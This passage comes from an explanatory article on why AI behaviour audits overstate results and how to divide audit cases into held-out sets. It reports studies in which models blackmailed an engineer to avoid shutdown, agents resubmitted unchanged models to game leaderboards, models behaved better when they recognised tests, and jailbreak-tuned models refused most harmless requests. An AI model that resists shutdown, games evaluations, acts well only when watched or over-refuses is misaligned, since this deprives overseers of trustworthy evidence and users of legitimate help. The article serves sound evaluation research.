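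Many of the gains on the search set were enormous, up to 77 points on the mathematics questions and 100 on the household chores. Ding and colleagues then ran the new harnesses on held-out cases. Leaving aside the chores, they could compare 15 combinations of system, model and task:

- in 13, the gain on held-out cases was smaller than on the search set;
- in 8, it was less than half as large;
- in 4, the new harness did worse than the original.

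To find out where the gains came from, an AI agent looked for parts of each harness that exploited peculiarities of the benchmark. After a person checked its findings, the agent switched those parts off. In the 21 combinations with a statistically significant gain, this removed 54% of the gain on average. Another 14% of the gain came from using more computation, since the original harness improved by that amount when it could make as many model calls as the new one.

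The 54% is a lower bound on overfitting, because the agent could only remove what it recognised. It found no shortcut in two software repair harnesses that had gained 8.3 and 12.5 points on 48 search tasks, but both did worse than the original on held-out tasks. Reading a new prompt for suspicious rules is therefore not enough to establish that it will work on other tasks.

Keeping the harness that scored best on separate validation cases helped somewhat. Ding and colleagues tried this with one of the three systems. It raised the average held-out score by 8.0 points on the chores, 8.5 on software repair and 0.8 on mathematics, and lowered it slightly on the creative task. But it improved the held-out result in only 10 of 16 combinations and worsened it in the other 6. The validation sets were small, from 18 to 80 cases, and the proposer was given each candidate's total validation score, so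 these cases were not fully held out either.

### A held-out set can miss overfitting

The experiments seemed most successful on the chores, because the harnesses did almost as well on new games as on the search set. In the most extreme case, the new harness never called the language model. The proposer had written about 500 lines of ordinary code that matched words in the instructions, looked up where each object usually is and followed a fixed sequence of steps. This code completed every game in the search set and 93.3% of the held-out games.

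Ding and colleagues had tried to make the held-out games different. Of the 120 games, 75 involved types of task that the search set lacked, and another 20 took place in a bedroom, which the search set also lacked. Ding and colleagues suggest that the proposer, a strong model, may already have contained knowledge of this well-known benchmark and written that knowledge into the code.

The code is consistent with that suggestion, as it contains a rule for cooling objects in the fridge although no game in the search set involved cooling. This doesn't prove the suggestion, since any language model could write such a rule from general knowledge of fridges. But if the suggestion is right, the proposer could write rules for the held-out games without being shown them, so hiding those games would not make them new to it.

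The mathematics questions had a simpler fault. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one of the options was that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proven, and this was always the right answer. All three systems found this pattern, whether they were editing code, a skills document or a prompt. The same option appeared in 53 of the 124 test questions and was again always right. The smallest model, with its new harness, got all 53 right but only 22 of the other 71, or 31%. Its overall score of 60% is therefore a very poor measure of its mathematical ability, even though nobody had tuned on the test questions.

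Whether such rules count as overfitting depends on what the score is for. If the only goal is to win at the household simulator, 500 lines of code that never call a model are good enough. The score is misleading as evidence that the model can plan chores in an unfamiliar home. Although a held-out set protects against rules that fit particular cases, rules that fit the way all the cases were made can still score well on it.

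### Why the two bodies of evidence differ

| Study | Cases that guided the choice | What could change | What the search could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fregonara and colleagues | 509 to 11,040 | Four or five training settings | Total scores, for the final choice only |
| Witting and colleagues | Half of the data splits for each task | One choice from a fixed list | Total scores after each trial |
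| Ji | 24, plus 30 for selection | The text of three prompts | Failed examples |
| Ding and colleagues | 35 to 120 | Prompts, tools and code | Scores and usually transcripts for each case |

The studies differ in all these respects at once, and in subject, so nobody can tell from them how much each difference contributes. The theory does predict the direction of each difference's effect.

Reusing a test set distorts results more when the set is small, because the random error in a score shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. The average gap from tuning on the test set was 0.1 points with 11,040 photographs and 1.8 points with 509 pairs of texts, although noisier training on the small datasets probably added to the difference.

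A learning rate affects every prediction a model makes, so it is a poor tool for correcting one particular example, but a prompt can refer to that example directly. A rule such as "choose this answer whenever it appears" is only possible when the change is free text or code, and a proposer can only come up with it after seeing enough detail to notice the pattern. Total scores alone would hardly have shown which answer was repeatedly correct.

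The hate speech experiment by Madras and colleagues falls somewhere in between, because it involved changing free text but had a few hundred examples to tune on.

Finally, the reassuring studies apply best to rankings. If every candidate has had the same contact with the test set, their scores are inflated by roughly the same amount, and the inflation mostly cancels when they are compared. It remains in an estimate of how often a system behaves well.

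### Where a behaviour audit falls

None of these studies measured the distortion in a behaviour audit, so we have to infer its likely size from how auditors usually work. They tend to have tens or hundreds of labelled cells, often from far fewer scenario families. They read transcripts, write free text in response and want an absolute pass rate. In all four respects, their work is more like the experiments with prompts and harnesses than those with training settings.

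Auditors risk little distortion if they write three prompts in advance and choose among them by total score on 1,000 cells from many families. Using fewer cells would increase the distortion, even if nobody read a transcript. If the 1.8-point gap on 509 pairs of texts is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, the same search on 100 cells would inflate the score by about 4 points. Reading failures and writing prompts to address them would probably inflate it further, but the evidence doesn't allow a good estimate of how much.

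Comparing the old prompt with the new one doesn't remove the problem, because the auditors wrote the new prompt after reading these cells, and the old prompt may never have had that advantage. The same kind of unequal comparison would have put RoBERTa in first place.

A fixed response would also score well in the phone contract audit. Most of the labels are "hold", so a prompt that tells the assistant never to change its answer would agree with roughly 80% of them or more, while failing every user who offers a sound argument. The prompt would score about as well on a held-out test set if the auditors drew that set at random from the same labelled cells.

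## What happens when a model is trained against its own behaviour evaluations?

When a language model fails an audit, its developer can edit its prompt or train it on new data. If the new data resemble the audit's scenarios, the model may pass the audit but still fail in other situations. Anthropic found this pattern in experiments, but also found that other training data improved behaviour well beyond the scenarios they contained.

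### The dispute over Claude 4

In 2025 Anthropic published a *system card*, a document describing how a developer tested a model, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The card was Anthropic's first to include a detailed assessment of *misalignment*, behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intends. An outside critic argued that passing such an assessment is weak evidence of good behaviour. On the critic's reading, Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots of the model during training, used the results to steer the training, and would release a snapshot once it passed enough of them. Such a procedure guarantees that the released model passes, however it behaves in other situations.

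Two kinds of bad model could pass the tests. One has learned exceptions for the situations in the tests, or passes by luck while similar snapshots fail similar tests. The other can tell when it is being tested and behaves well only then. The critic also pointed out that Apollo Research, an outside organisation, had advised against deployment after examining an early snapshot, but had not examined the released model.

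Several of the assessment's authors replied that they had not meant it as proof of safety, and that they considered the model safe to release mainly because it lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe. Most of the assessment had consisted of searching for new inputs that produced bad behaviour, so there was often no fixed set of cases to fit. One author conceded that the same problem can recur with the search techniques, because a developer could keep training until its best ones find nothing.

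Another author admitted that the team had not kept training and testing completely separate, and had not deliberately ignored any evaluation until the end. When an evaluation had strongly influenced training, however, the team gave more weight to others. The author also thought a deceptive model would probably have slipped up in some earlier snapshot.

These replies weaken the charge that Anthropic fitted the model to a fixed list of cases, but they don't remove the problem of the stopping rule. How serious that problem is depends on what Anthropic could change in response to the results. Using them to pick one of 20 finished snapshots or prompts adds only a little to the possible error, but training data written in response to particular failures can carry far more information about the tests.

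The critic wanted some evaluations to be saved for the final snapshot, but saw a problem with this. If the model fails one, the developer will presumably try to fix it, and the evaluation will then have guided a change to the model.

The researchers said they had chosen not to try the most direct fix for one alarming behaviour, in which the model blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. They didn't understand what caused the behaviour, and the only targeted remedy they could have tried was training the model on data much like the test, which they considered unacceptably narrow. Anthropic later tried this kind of training.

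### Training on scenarios like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports results from an evaluation that used *honeypots*, fictional scenarios that give the model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In the blackmail scenario, the model reads a company's e-mails and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that there is evidence he is having an affair. Two other honeypots offered chances to sabotage research and to frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

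The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios with a structure similar to the test's, then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which, according to a judge, the assistant had resisted the temptation. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%, even though every example showed the right action.

The researchers next improved the responses by giving the assistant extra instructions while generating the transcripts, such as to acknowledge uncertainty and oppose deception. With these instructions, which were deleted before training, the assistant tended to explain its ethical reasons, whereas before it had often just ignored the temptation. Training on these responses cut misbehaviour to about 3%, and roughly tripling the data cut it to about 1%.

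| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant also gives good reasons | 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the honeypot-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment on Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers a broader range of misbehaviour. If the honeypots had been the only test, the problem would have looked almost solved. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

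In the advice data in the last row, a user faced the dilemma instead of the assistant, which had no tools and only gave advice. In one example, a security specialist for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to do more without human approval. Training on this dataset improved behaviour in the honeypots as much as training on the largest honeypot set, with a twenty-eighth of the data. On an older version of the automated assessment, the model trained on the advice data also had the lowest overall misbehaviour of the models compared, which included models trained on the smaller and the larger honeypot sets.

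The advice data needed good responses, in addition to looking different from the test. As the last step in preparing these responses, Claude rewrote each one to fit Anthropic's *constitution*, a document describing how its models should think and behave. When the researchers left out that step, the rate of misbehaviour in the honeypots was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The quality of the responses seems to have produced most of the gain.

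A model trained on honeypots may blackmail less in tests only because it has learned how to act in honeypots. A lower blackmail rate is better evidence of a general change when the model has only learned to advise other people, because its training included no honeypots.

Other training data that did not resemble the evaluation also helped. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of well-behaved AI systems reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think that their earlier safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats, left gaps when the model had to act through tools, and that in those gaps the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. If so, training on more honeypots would fill only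 one of the gaps.

They do consider training on the test distribution sensible for a narrow problem, such as susceptibility to one specific *jailbreak* (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards). In that case, the test may cover nearly everything the developer wants to fix, whereas they regard the honeypots as a small sample of a much broader failure.

### What "held out" covered

Kutasov and colleagues describe the honeypot evaluation as held out because it lay outside the rest of their training distribution. They still relied partly on its results to choose among eight sets of extra instructions and many versions of the data. Their process for writing advice scenarios also began with a summary of the failure, which was the model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its interests.

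In audit terms, the honeypots were therefore consulted cells, and they were used to select the advice data. The final 1% is probably slightly too low as a result. Selection can't plausibly explain the fall from 22%, because the one-sentence summary contains little information about particular cells and choosing among a few dozen datasets produces much smaller errors. The broader assessment is still more informative, since the honeypot-trained models improved on the honeypots but not on that assessment.

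Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the honeypot-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the two Claude 4.6 models. These later models also had other improvements to their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the honeypot data.

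Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the same kind of evaluation. The two near-zero scores look alike, although one model had been trained on similar scenarios and the other had not. To compare them, a reader would need to know what was in the training data and which results had guided its design. A developer's statement that an evaluation was "not in the training data" covers only the first.

### Agents that climb benchmarks

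*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, uses a stricter division of tests. It is the full account of the AI agents that proposed training methods for ten kinds of failure. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They trained a small open model with each method for about 30 minutes, read the model's scores, and proposed another method. This is *hill-climbing*, a search that repeatedly looks for changes that raise a score.

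| Tests | What the agents learned | What the results decided |
|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing benchmarks, three to five for each failure | Their names and scores | Which methods to try next |
| Capability benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions | Whether the model passed | Which methods to disqualify |
| One held-out benchmark for each failure | No examples or scores | Which leading method to test further |
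| Behavioural audits with Petri, an open-source tool | No examples or scores | Nothing |

For each hill-climbing benchmark $b$, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the *geometric mean* of these shares, which for $m$ benchmarks is $(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_m)^{1/m}$. Under this measure, an agent gains little by solving one benchmark and neglecting the rest. Suppose a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third. The ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is 20%. If the method fails to improve the score on even one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

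According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for exploiting flaws in a reward. The capability check disqualified a method only if the trained model's confidence interval on some benchmark fell entirely below the untrained model's, so it could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following accuracy fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

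The held-out benchmark tested the same kind of failure with different material. To prevent leaks, Chen and colleagues stored its data under a separate user account, where the agents had no permission to read it. In all ten cases, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Nobody had used the held-out scores to build the leaderboard, so this comparison is a fair test of the top method.

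The researchers then used the same benchmark to choose methods for further tests, selecting the one with the highest held-out score from the three leading methods for each failure. Chen and colleagues say that the benchmark became a validation set (a selection set) for that choice. The same results can therefore give an unbiased test of one claim and a biased test of another, depending on which decisions they have already influenced.

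The researchers used Petri for the final test of the chosen methods. In each audit, a language model invented a new scenario and talked to the target for one, three or five turns, and a judge then scored the worst behaviour in the conversation. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and length of conversation. They also kept their advantage on the held-out benchmark when the researchers applied them to models up to 4.7 times larger.

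### Why one benchmark was not enough

Chen and colleagues tested whether the variety of benchmarks mattered by giving one team of agents a single benchmark for *prompt injection*, in which a model wrongly obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2% on one other prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse than before on another (−12%).

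A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave similar results. Three teams of eight agents worked to improve scores, each team on a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three benchmarks. On the measures a team had not tried to improve, its winner's average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

The agents had never seen a test example from these benchmarks, so they couldn't copy individual examples. But repeated total scores can still guide a search, and a method can become suited to whatever is peculiar to a whole benchmark. Chen and colleagues' claim that an agent without access to test examples cannot overfit a benchmark is therefore too strong. If the researchers had held out a random half of the prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method would probably have done well on that half too. They noticed the problem because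 they tested the method on different benchmarks.

Optimising for a single jailbreak benchmark also rewarded models for refusing more requests of every kind. On one benchmark, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80% of the gap, while those that passed closed 29%. Some of the trained models answered only 6% of harmless requests.

The hill-climbing scores also contain some luck. The best method was the highest scorer of roughly 150, so its score is biased upwards, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Some agents tried to exploit this luck by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a better score. A monitor detected cheating in the work on 39 of 1,601 methods, and 26 of these cases were such resubmissions. One of them reached the top three on its leaderboard.

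The researchers audited four methods for each of two failures to see whether better scores meant better behaviour. The figures below are Petri scores from 1 to 10, where lower is better.

| Place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

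Mid-ranked methods on the leaderboard achieved nearly all the improvement seen in the audit. For deception, the top-ranked method did no better than a mid-ranked one. This would be expected if the gains from the middle to the top of the leaderboard came from luck or from fitting the benchmarks, but real improvements with diminishing returns could produce the same pattern. Chen and colleagues leave the question open because they audited so few methods.

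In a variation on the sycophancy experiment, the researchers required each new method to be unusually original. The winning method scored higher on the hill-climbing benchmarks than the winner of the ordinary run, but it did worse in the Petri audits, where it was barely better than the untrained model. A single reversal like this could be due to chance, but the researchers would have missed it if they had looked only at the scores the agents were trying to raise.

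In another experiment, Petri served as the development set. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early snapshot of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Petri scores guided the search. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full training. Anthropic describes the scores as nearly matching. The result is promising, but a fair comparison would need an audit that had not guided the training of either model.

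### When the target recognises a test

Held-out cases protect against fitting to cases that somebody has already seen. They don't help if the model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, because it can recognise held-out cases as tests too.

Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of the audit's cells as tests. It behaves well in a share $a$ of those cells and in a share $b$ of the others. The expected pass rate is

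$$ra + (1-r)b$$

Suppose the model recognises 60% of the held-out cells as tests ($r$), and passes 99% of those ($a$) and 80% of the rest ($b$). The audit then reports a pass rate of about 91%. In real use, where the model seldom thinks it is being tested, the pass rate will be close to $b$, or 80%. Adding more held-out cells of the same kind makes the estimate more precise, but it remains about 11 points too high. If training then teaches the model to recognise 90% of the cells, the reported rate rises to about 97%, although behaviour in real use has not changed.

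In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to reason about a written set of principles before acting. They did this to try to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly in a test. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed substantially from the training scenarios. The rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%.

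This is an excellent held-out result by the usual standard. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test of their alignment, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer and that its absence made them more common. They therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from recognising tests. Because the new scenarios were unlike the training data, the main worry was that the models may have picked up on features that artificial tests share, rather than overfitted to known cases.

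Developers can check for some of this. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose original training data predated Anthropic's publication of the honeypots, so the models could not have recognised the scenarios from reading about them, though they might still have noticed that a situation looked contrived. When Chen and colleagues trained against Petri, they had the judge rate how aware the target seemed of being evaluated, and rejected any method that clearly increased this awareness.

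That rule removes an obvious incentive to train models that spot tests, but it compares each trained model with the untrained one, so any awareness present from the start can remain. The judge also rates conversations, so it may miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it. The critic of the Claude 4 assessment had raised a similar objection, because Anthropic had measured recognition mainly by counting the model's spontaneous remarks in one kind of evaluation. A low count is reassuring only to the extent that models tend to mention the tests they recognise.

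## How should the cells of an audit be divided?

A held-out cell can expose a faulty change only if it differs from the development cells in the respect that matters. A prompt fitted to one phone bill, for example, will pass any number of new cells about that bill. Auditors therefore need to decide what they want to claim about the assistant before they divide the cells, because the claim determines how the held-out cells must differ from the development cells.

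### What has to be new in the test

Suppose the auditors have rewritten the assistant's prompt and it does better on the development set. They could go on to make several claims about it:

| Claim about the new prompt | What has to be new | What to hold out |
|---|---|---|
| It works however users phrase these objections | Wordings | Some paraphrases from every family |
| It works for other questions of this kind | Situations | Whole families |
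| It works against other kinds of pressure | Conditions | Every cell of one or more conditions |
| It makes the assistant more honest in general | Kinds of behaviour | Separate audits of other behaviours |

The first claim is narrow but sometimes enough. If a phone company's assistant answers the same 50 questions all year, new wordings of those questions are a fair test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy across all questions like them. Accuracy across all similar questions needs a larger margin of error, because a different sample of questions could have given a different score. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the fixed set but not across all similar questions.

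Most audits aim for at least the second claim. Whether the test supports anything broader depends on where the cells came from. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which presents a way to patch the safety of fine-tuned models, uses about 60% of each benchmark's prompts to fit the method and the rest to test it. The paper describes the result as generalisation within that suite of benchmarks and doesn't claim that the method transfers to a different kind of prompt.

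Behaviour under one kind of pressure can be a poor guide to behaviour under another. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, wrote short dialogues in which a student presses an AI tutor to accept a misconception. GPT-5.2 gave way more often when the student cited their notes or asked not to be told they were wrong than when the student used misplaced technical jargon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was quite vulnerable to the jargon. An auditor who wants to claim that an assistant withstands pressure in general should therefore keep at least one kind of pressure out of development. If only one is kept out, failing that test would refute the general claim, but passing it would support the claim only weakly.

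Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a division by kind of behaviour. The researchers invented 52 errors that a *reward model*, which scores a chatbot's replies during training, might make. One was giving high scores to recipes that contained chocolate, even for omelettes. Claude 3.5 Haiku first learned from model-written documents that reward models make all 52 errors. The researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of them and kept five for the test. They also tested it on new errors introduced only at test time. The model exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit.

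Testing the model on more recipes would have shown only whether it had learned to add chocolate. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except the model's belief that reward models favour them, so a model that generalises from 47 of them to the other five has probably learned to seek high scores. The model had not been trained to perform the five held-out behaviours, but it had read about them, so they were not entirely new to it. Five is also too few to estimate how far the tendency extends, although it is enough to show that the model learned something more general than 47 separate habits.

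### Why paraphrases belong together

Dividing the 1,000 phone contract cells at random doesn't test new situations. Suppose the auditors randomly assign 500 cells to development, 200 to selection and 300 to the test. Each test cell has 19 other cells in its family, and on average nine or ten of them will be in the development set. The chance that none will be there is less than one in 500,000. If an auditor reads a failure about an employer who pays half the bill and adds a sentence about such employers to the prompt, the test will contain other wordings of the same case, so the sentence will seem to work on unseen cells.

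The remedy is to assign each scenario family as a whole to one set. All 20 cells about the two phone contracts go into the same set, whatever their condition or wording. *Not Safe for All* (2026), a paper on the safety filters of image generators, keeps each prompt and its five paraphrases in different dialects in the same set.

The distortion caused by a leaking division varies widely. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) measured it in software that sorts purchases into categories. When the same item description could appear in both training and test data, accuracy was 0.8 to 8.6 percentage points higher in all 24 comparisons that used trained word-based models. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) found a much larger effect in a small classifier that read a model's internal activations to detect unsafe requests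 that came with images. The classifier caught 88.0% of the unsafe test cases when the researchers kept identical request texts on the same side of the division, but 29.9% when they also kept the same images from appearing on both sides.

In that second example, the researchers grouped the cases by the wrong feature. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports a similar mistake with GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns 100 school mathematics questions into 250 templates with changeable details. Qiu first divided the templates separately within each level of difficulty. Since every question has templates at two or three levels, between 28 and 37 of the original questions ended up on both sides of the split. Qiu had to repeat the analysis, dividing by original question, to find out that the leak was harmless in this case and hardly changed the main results.

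Before dividing an audit, auditors should list everything that cells could share, such as the situation, the facts in it, an attached document or an image. Two families that share an important element should count as one. Software can help by searching for overlapping text. The check for *Not Safe for All* found no exact duplicates across the division and only one pair with an overlap score as high as 0.68 out of 1. But such a search would miss that a scenario about a gym membership, with an employer who pays half, is the phone contract scenario in different words. Somebody has to read the scenario descriptions, preferably someone who won't be writing prompts.

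### Scenario authors, generating models and labellers

Even when families are kept whole, the same author may have written families in both the development and test sets. One person may always put the cheaper contract first, or a language model may make every mistaken user sound annoyed. A prompt can rely on such habits, just as some of the harnesses described earlier relied on an answer option that was always correct.

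The purchase data give some idea of how much the division can affect a score. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, one fine-tuned model's accuracy was 43.8% with a random division, 40.4% when identical items were kept together, and 32.6% when all purchases from the same supplier were kept together. Even in the last division, identical items could still appear in both the training and test data, because different suppliers sell the same items. The model scored 45.5% on test items whose text also appeared in the training data and 22.4% on the others.

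In an audit, the nearest equivalent of a supplier is whoever wrote the scenarios. If a language model wrote the development families, another model or a person can write some of the test families. The auditors should then run the old prompt on both sets, because the new author's scenarios may simply be harder. Suppose the old prompt passes 70% of the development cells and 64% of the test cells, and the new one passes 88% and 72%. The new prompt's 16-point gap between the two sets would overstate any overfitting, because the old prompt already had a six-point gap. The new prompt's gain over the old one was 18 points on the development cells and eight on the test cells.

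If one person labels every cell, a prompt can become fitted to that person's view of borderline cases, and a test with the same person's labels will not reveal it. Having a second person label the test set helps, but a lower score could then mean that the two labellers disagree about the criterion. To check for this, both can independently label a sample from each set before anyone tunes the prompt. If they agree, a lower test score is unlikely to come from the change of labeller.

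### Dividing 50 families

With 50 families of 20 cells, a reasonable division is:

| Set | Families | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 25 | 500 |
| Selection | 10 | 200 |
| Held-out test | 15 | 300 |

The development set is the largest because auditors need to see many different failures to avoid writing a prompt around a few of them. The selection set can be smaller because it only has to rank finished prompts, which are all run on the same cells. The auditors should draw the families at random and record the division before the first run. Taking the last 15 families written would be risky, since scenarios often get harder or more repetitive as an author goes on.

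Other proportions make sense for other purposes. Kasneci and Kasneci kept all the cells for each misconception together when they divided their tutoring benchmark, putting 108 families (972 cells) in the development set and 252 (2,268 cells) in the test set. They were measuring two existing models, so they could put most of the families in the test set. A team that expects to rewrite its prompt many times needs more families for development.

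All 100 labelled cells in the phone contract audit are in the development set, so the test set needs its own labels. The right behaviour is the same for every paraphrase that keeps an objection's meaning, so people can label each of the four conditions once per family. Labelling 300 cells this way takes 60 judgements.

### How much information 300 cells carry

Keeping families together makes the test fair, but doesn't make its cells independent. Survey statisticians measure the cost of related observations with the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate:

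$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of cells in a family and $\rho$ is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of total variance that lies between families. If $\rho$ is 0, cells in the same family are no more alike than cells in different families, and if it is 1, all cells in a family pass or fail together.

With 20 cells per family and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8. The 300 test cells then carry as much information as about 62 independent ones. At a pass rate of 80%, the standard error is about 5.1 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 90%. If the cells were independent, the standard error would be 2.3 points. If the families differ in size, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) recommends the average size as a reasonable approximation for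 $m$.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and measured values vary widely. For *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines whom language models name in their answers, four models each answered 120 prompts five times. The correlation among the 20 answers to a prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were worth only 407 independent ones. Qiu found a correlation of 0.74 among variants of one mathematics template, partly because averaging 16 attempts at each problem had removed some of the noise. Software repair tasks from the same code repository had a correlation of only 0.037. Applied to the 300 test cells, these values give:

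| Source of the correlation | ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent cells | Standard error at an 80% pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks from one repository | 0.037 | 1.7 | 176 | 3.0 points |
| The assumption above | 0.2 | 4.8 | 62 | 5.1 points |
| Answers to one prompt | 0.258 | 5.9 | 51 | 5.6 points |
| Variants of one mathematics template | 0.74 | 15.1 | 20 | 9.0 points |

Auditors can estimate their own design effect by running the original prompt on the 25 development families and measuring how much pass rates vary between families. If cells were independent, the pass rates of families with 20 cells would have a standard deviation of about nine points around 80%. If the standard deviation is 20 points instead, the variance is nearly five times as large, and that ratio is the design effect. The estimate is rough with only 25 families, and the correlation within families can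 change when the prompt does.

Adding paraphrases to each family does little to improve precision. Even with unlimited paraphrases, 15 families at a correlation of 0.2 would be worth at most 75 independent cells (15 divided by 0.2), and the standard error would stay above 4.6 points. Spreading the same 300 cells over 60 families of five would reduce it to 3.1 points. Qiu observed this effect in scores on 100 mathematics problems, which had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants each of ten templates.

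The design effect applies to a single pass rate. When an auditor runs two prompts on the same families, much of the variation between families affects both prompts and cancels in the comparison. *Who Gets Named* similarly has every model answer every prompt, and it warns that applying the design effect to differences between models would correct in the wrong direction. To compare two prompts, an auditor can calculate the difference in pass rate for each family and base the standard error on those differences.

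### When no cell fails

If all 300 cells pass, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which is too optimistic. The *rule of three* instead gives an upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, when $n$ independent cells all pass. If the true failure rate is $f$, the chance of this happening is $(1-f)^n$, which falls to 5% when $f$ is about $3/n$. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of a safety test with 520 prompts and no harmful replies, where the exact bound is 0.57%.

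If the 300 cells were independent, the bound would be 1%. They are equivalent to only about 62 independent cells, so the bound is about 4.8%, or one failure in 21 conversations. This difference matters a great deal for rare and serious failures.

The 4.8% is only an approximation. Kaur warns against treating the effective number of cells as a real sample size, and recommends a model of the dependence such as the *beta-binomial*, in which each family has its own failure rate. With 15 families and a correlation of 0.2, that model gives a bound of about 2.6%. If failures always affected whole families, there would be only 15 observations and the bound would be about 18%. A test without failures can't show which of these bounds is closer to the truth, because auditors can't see whether failures cluster unless some occur. They have to take the correlation from the development set or report the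 bound for several values of the correlation.

Auditors should also say whether they counted prompts or responses. Kaur describes a result from the documentation of Anthropic's Claude 2, in which the model gave a harmful response to four of 328 held-out prompts. The developers had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers know how many prompts produced a harmful response, but not how many responses were harmful. A bound on the failure rate also applies only to situations like those in the test. An assistant that never fails on consumer contracts might often fail on medical questions.

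### Conditions and rare, severe cases

Randomly assigning only 50 families can produce unbalanced sets. *Stratifying* avoids this by sorting the families into groups, then drawing from each group in the same proportions.

In the phone contract audit, every family contains every condition, so the conditions balance automatically and the test set has 75 cells of each. If some families had no sound argument, the auditors would have to balance the conditions by hand. Subject is probably the next most important feature to balance, because the models studied by Yang and colleagues gave way far more often on personal choices than on easily checked facts. If 20 of the 50 families concern personal choices, ten should go to development, four to selection and six to the test set.

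Stratifying also keeps the mix of cases from changing by chance. Qiu tested this on 500 mathematics problems in 35 groups defined by subject and difficulty. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 58% of the time when each sample took all its problems from 12 of the groups, and 99% of the time when every sample had the same mix.

Even when conditions are balanced, the overall pass rate is not meaningful by itself, because the "never change your answer" prompt described earlier could still pass 75% of the test cells. The auditors should report each condition separately, although these estimates will be less precise. With five cells per family and the same correlation, the standard error for one condition at an 80% pass rate is about 6.2 points.

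Auditors should make sure that rare cases appear in both the development set and the test set. Suppose four of the 50 families concern medicine doses, where giving in to a mistaken user could injure somebody. If the auditors draw 15 test families at random, there is a 23% chance that the test will include none of the four. They should instead put two in development and two in the test, choosing at random which go where. They need the development cases to learn how the assistant fails when asked about doses, and the test cases to find out whether the fix worked.

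Two families still provide very little evidence. Their 40 cells provide about as much as eight independent cells would, so even if all 40 pass, a failure rate of 30% remains plausible. To support a claim about severe cases, the auditors need to write many more of them than would occur naturally. They then need to give each severe case less weight in the overall pass rate, or the rate will reflect an unrealistic mix of conversations. Qiu measured this kind of bias in the software repair tasks, where drawing every repository with equal probability lowered the average score by three to four points because repositories contain different numbers of tasks.

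### When there are too few families

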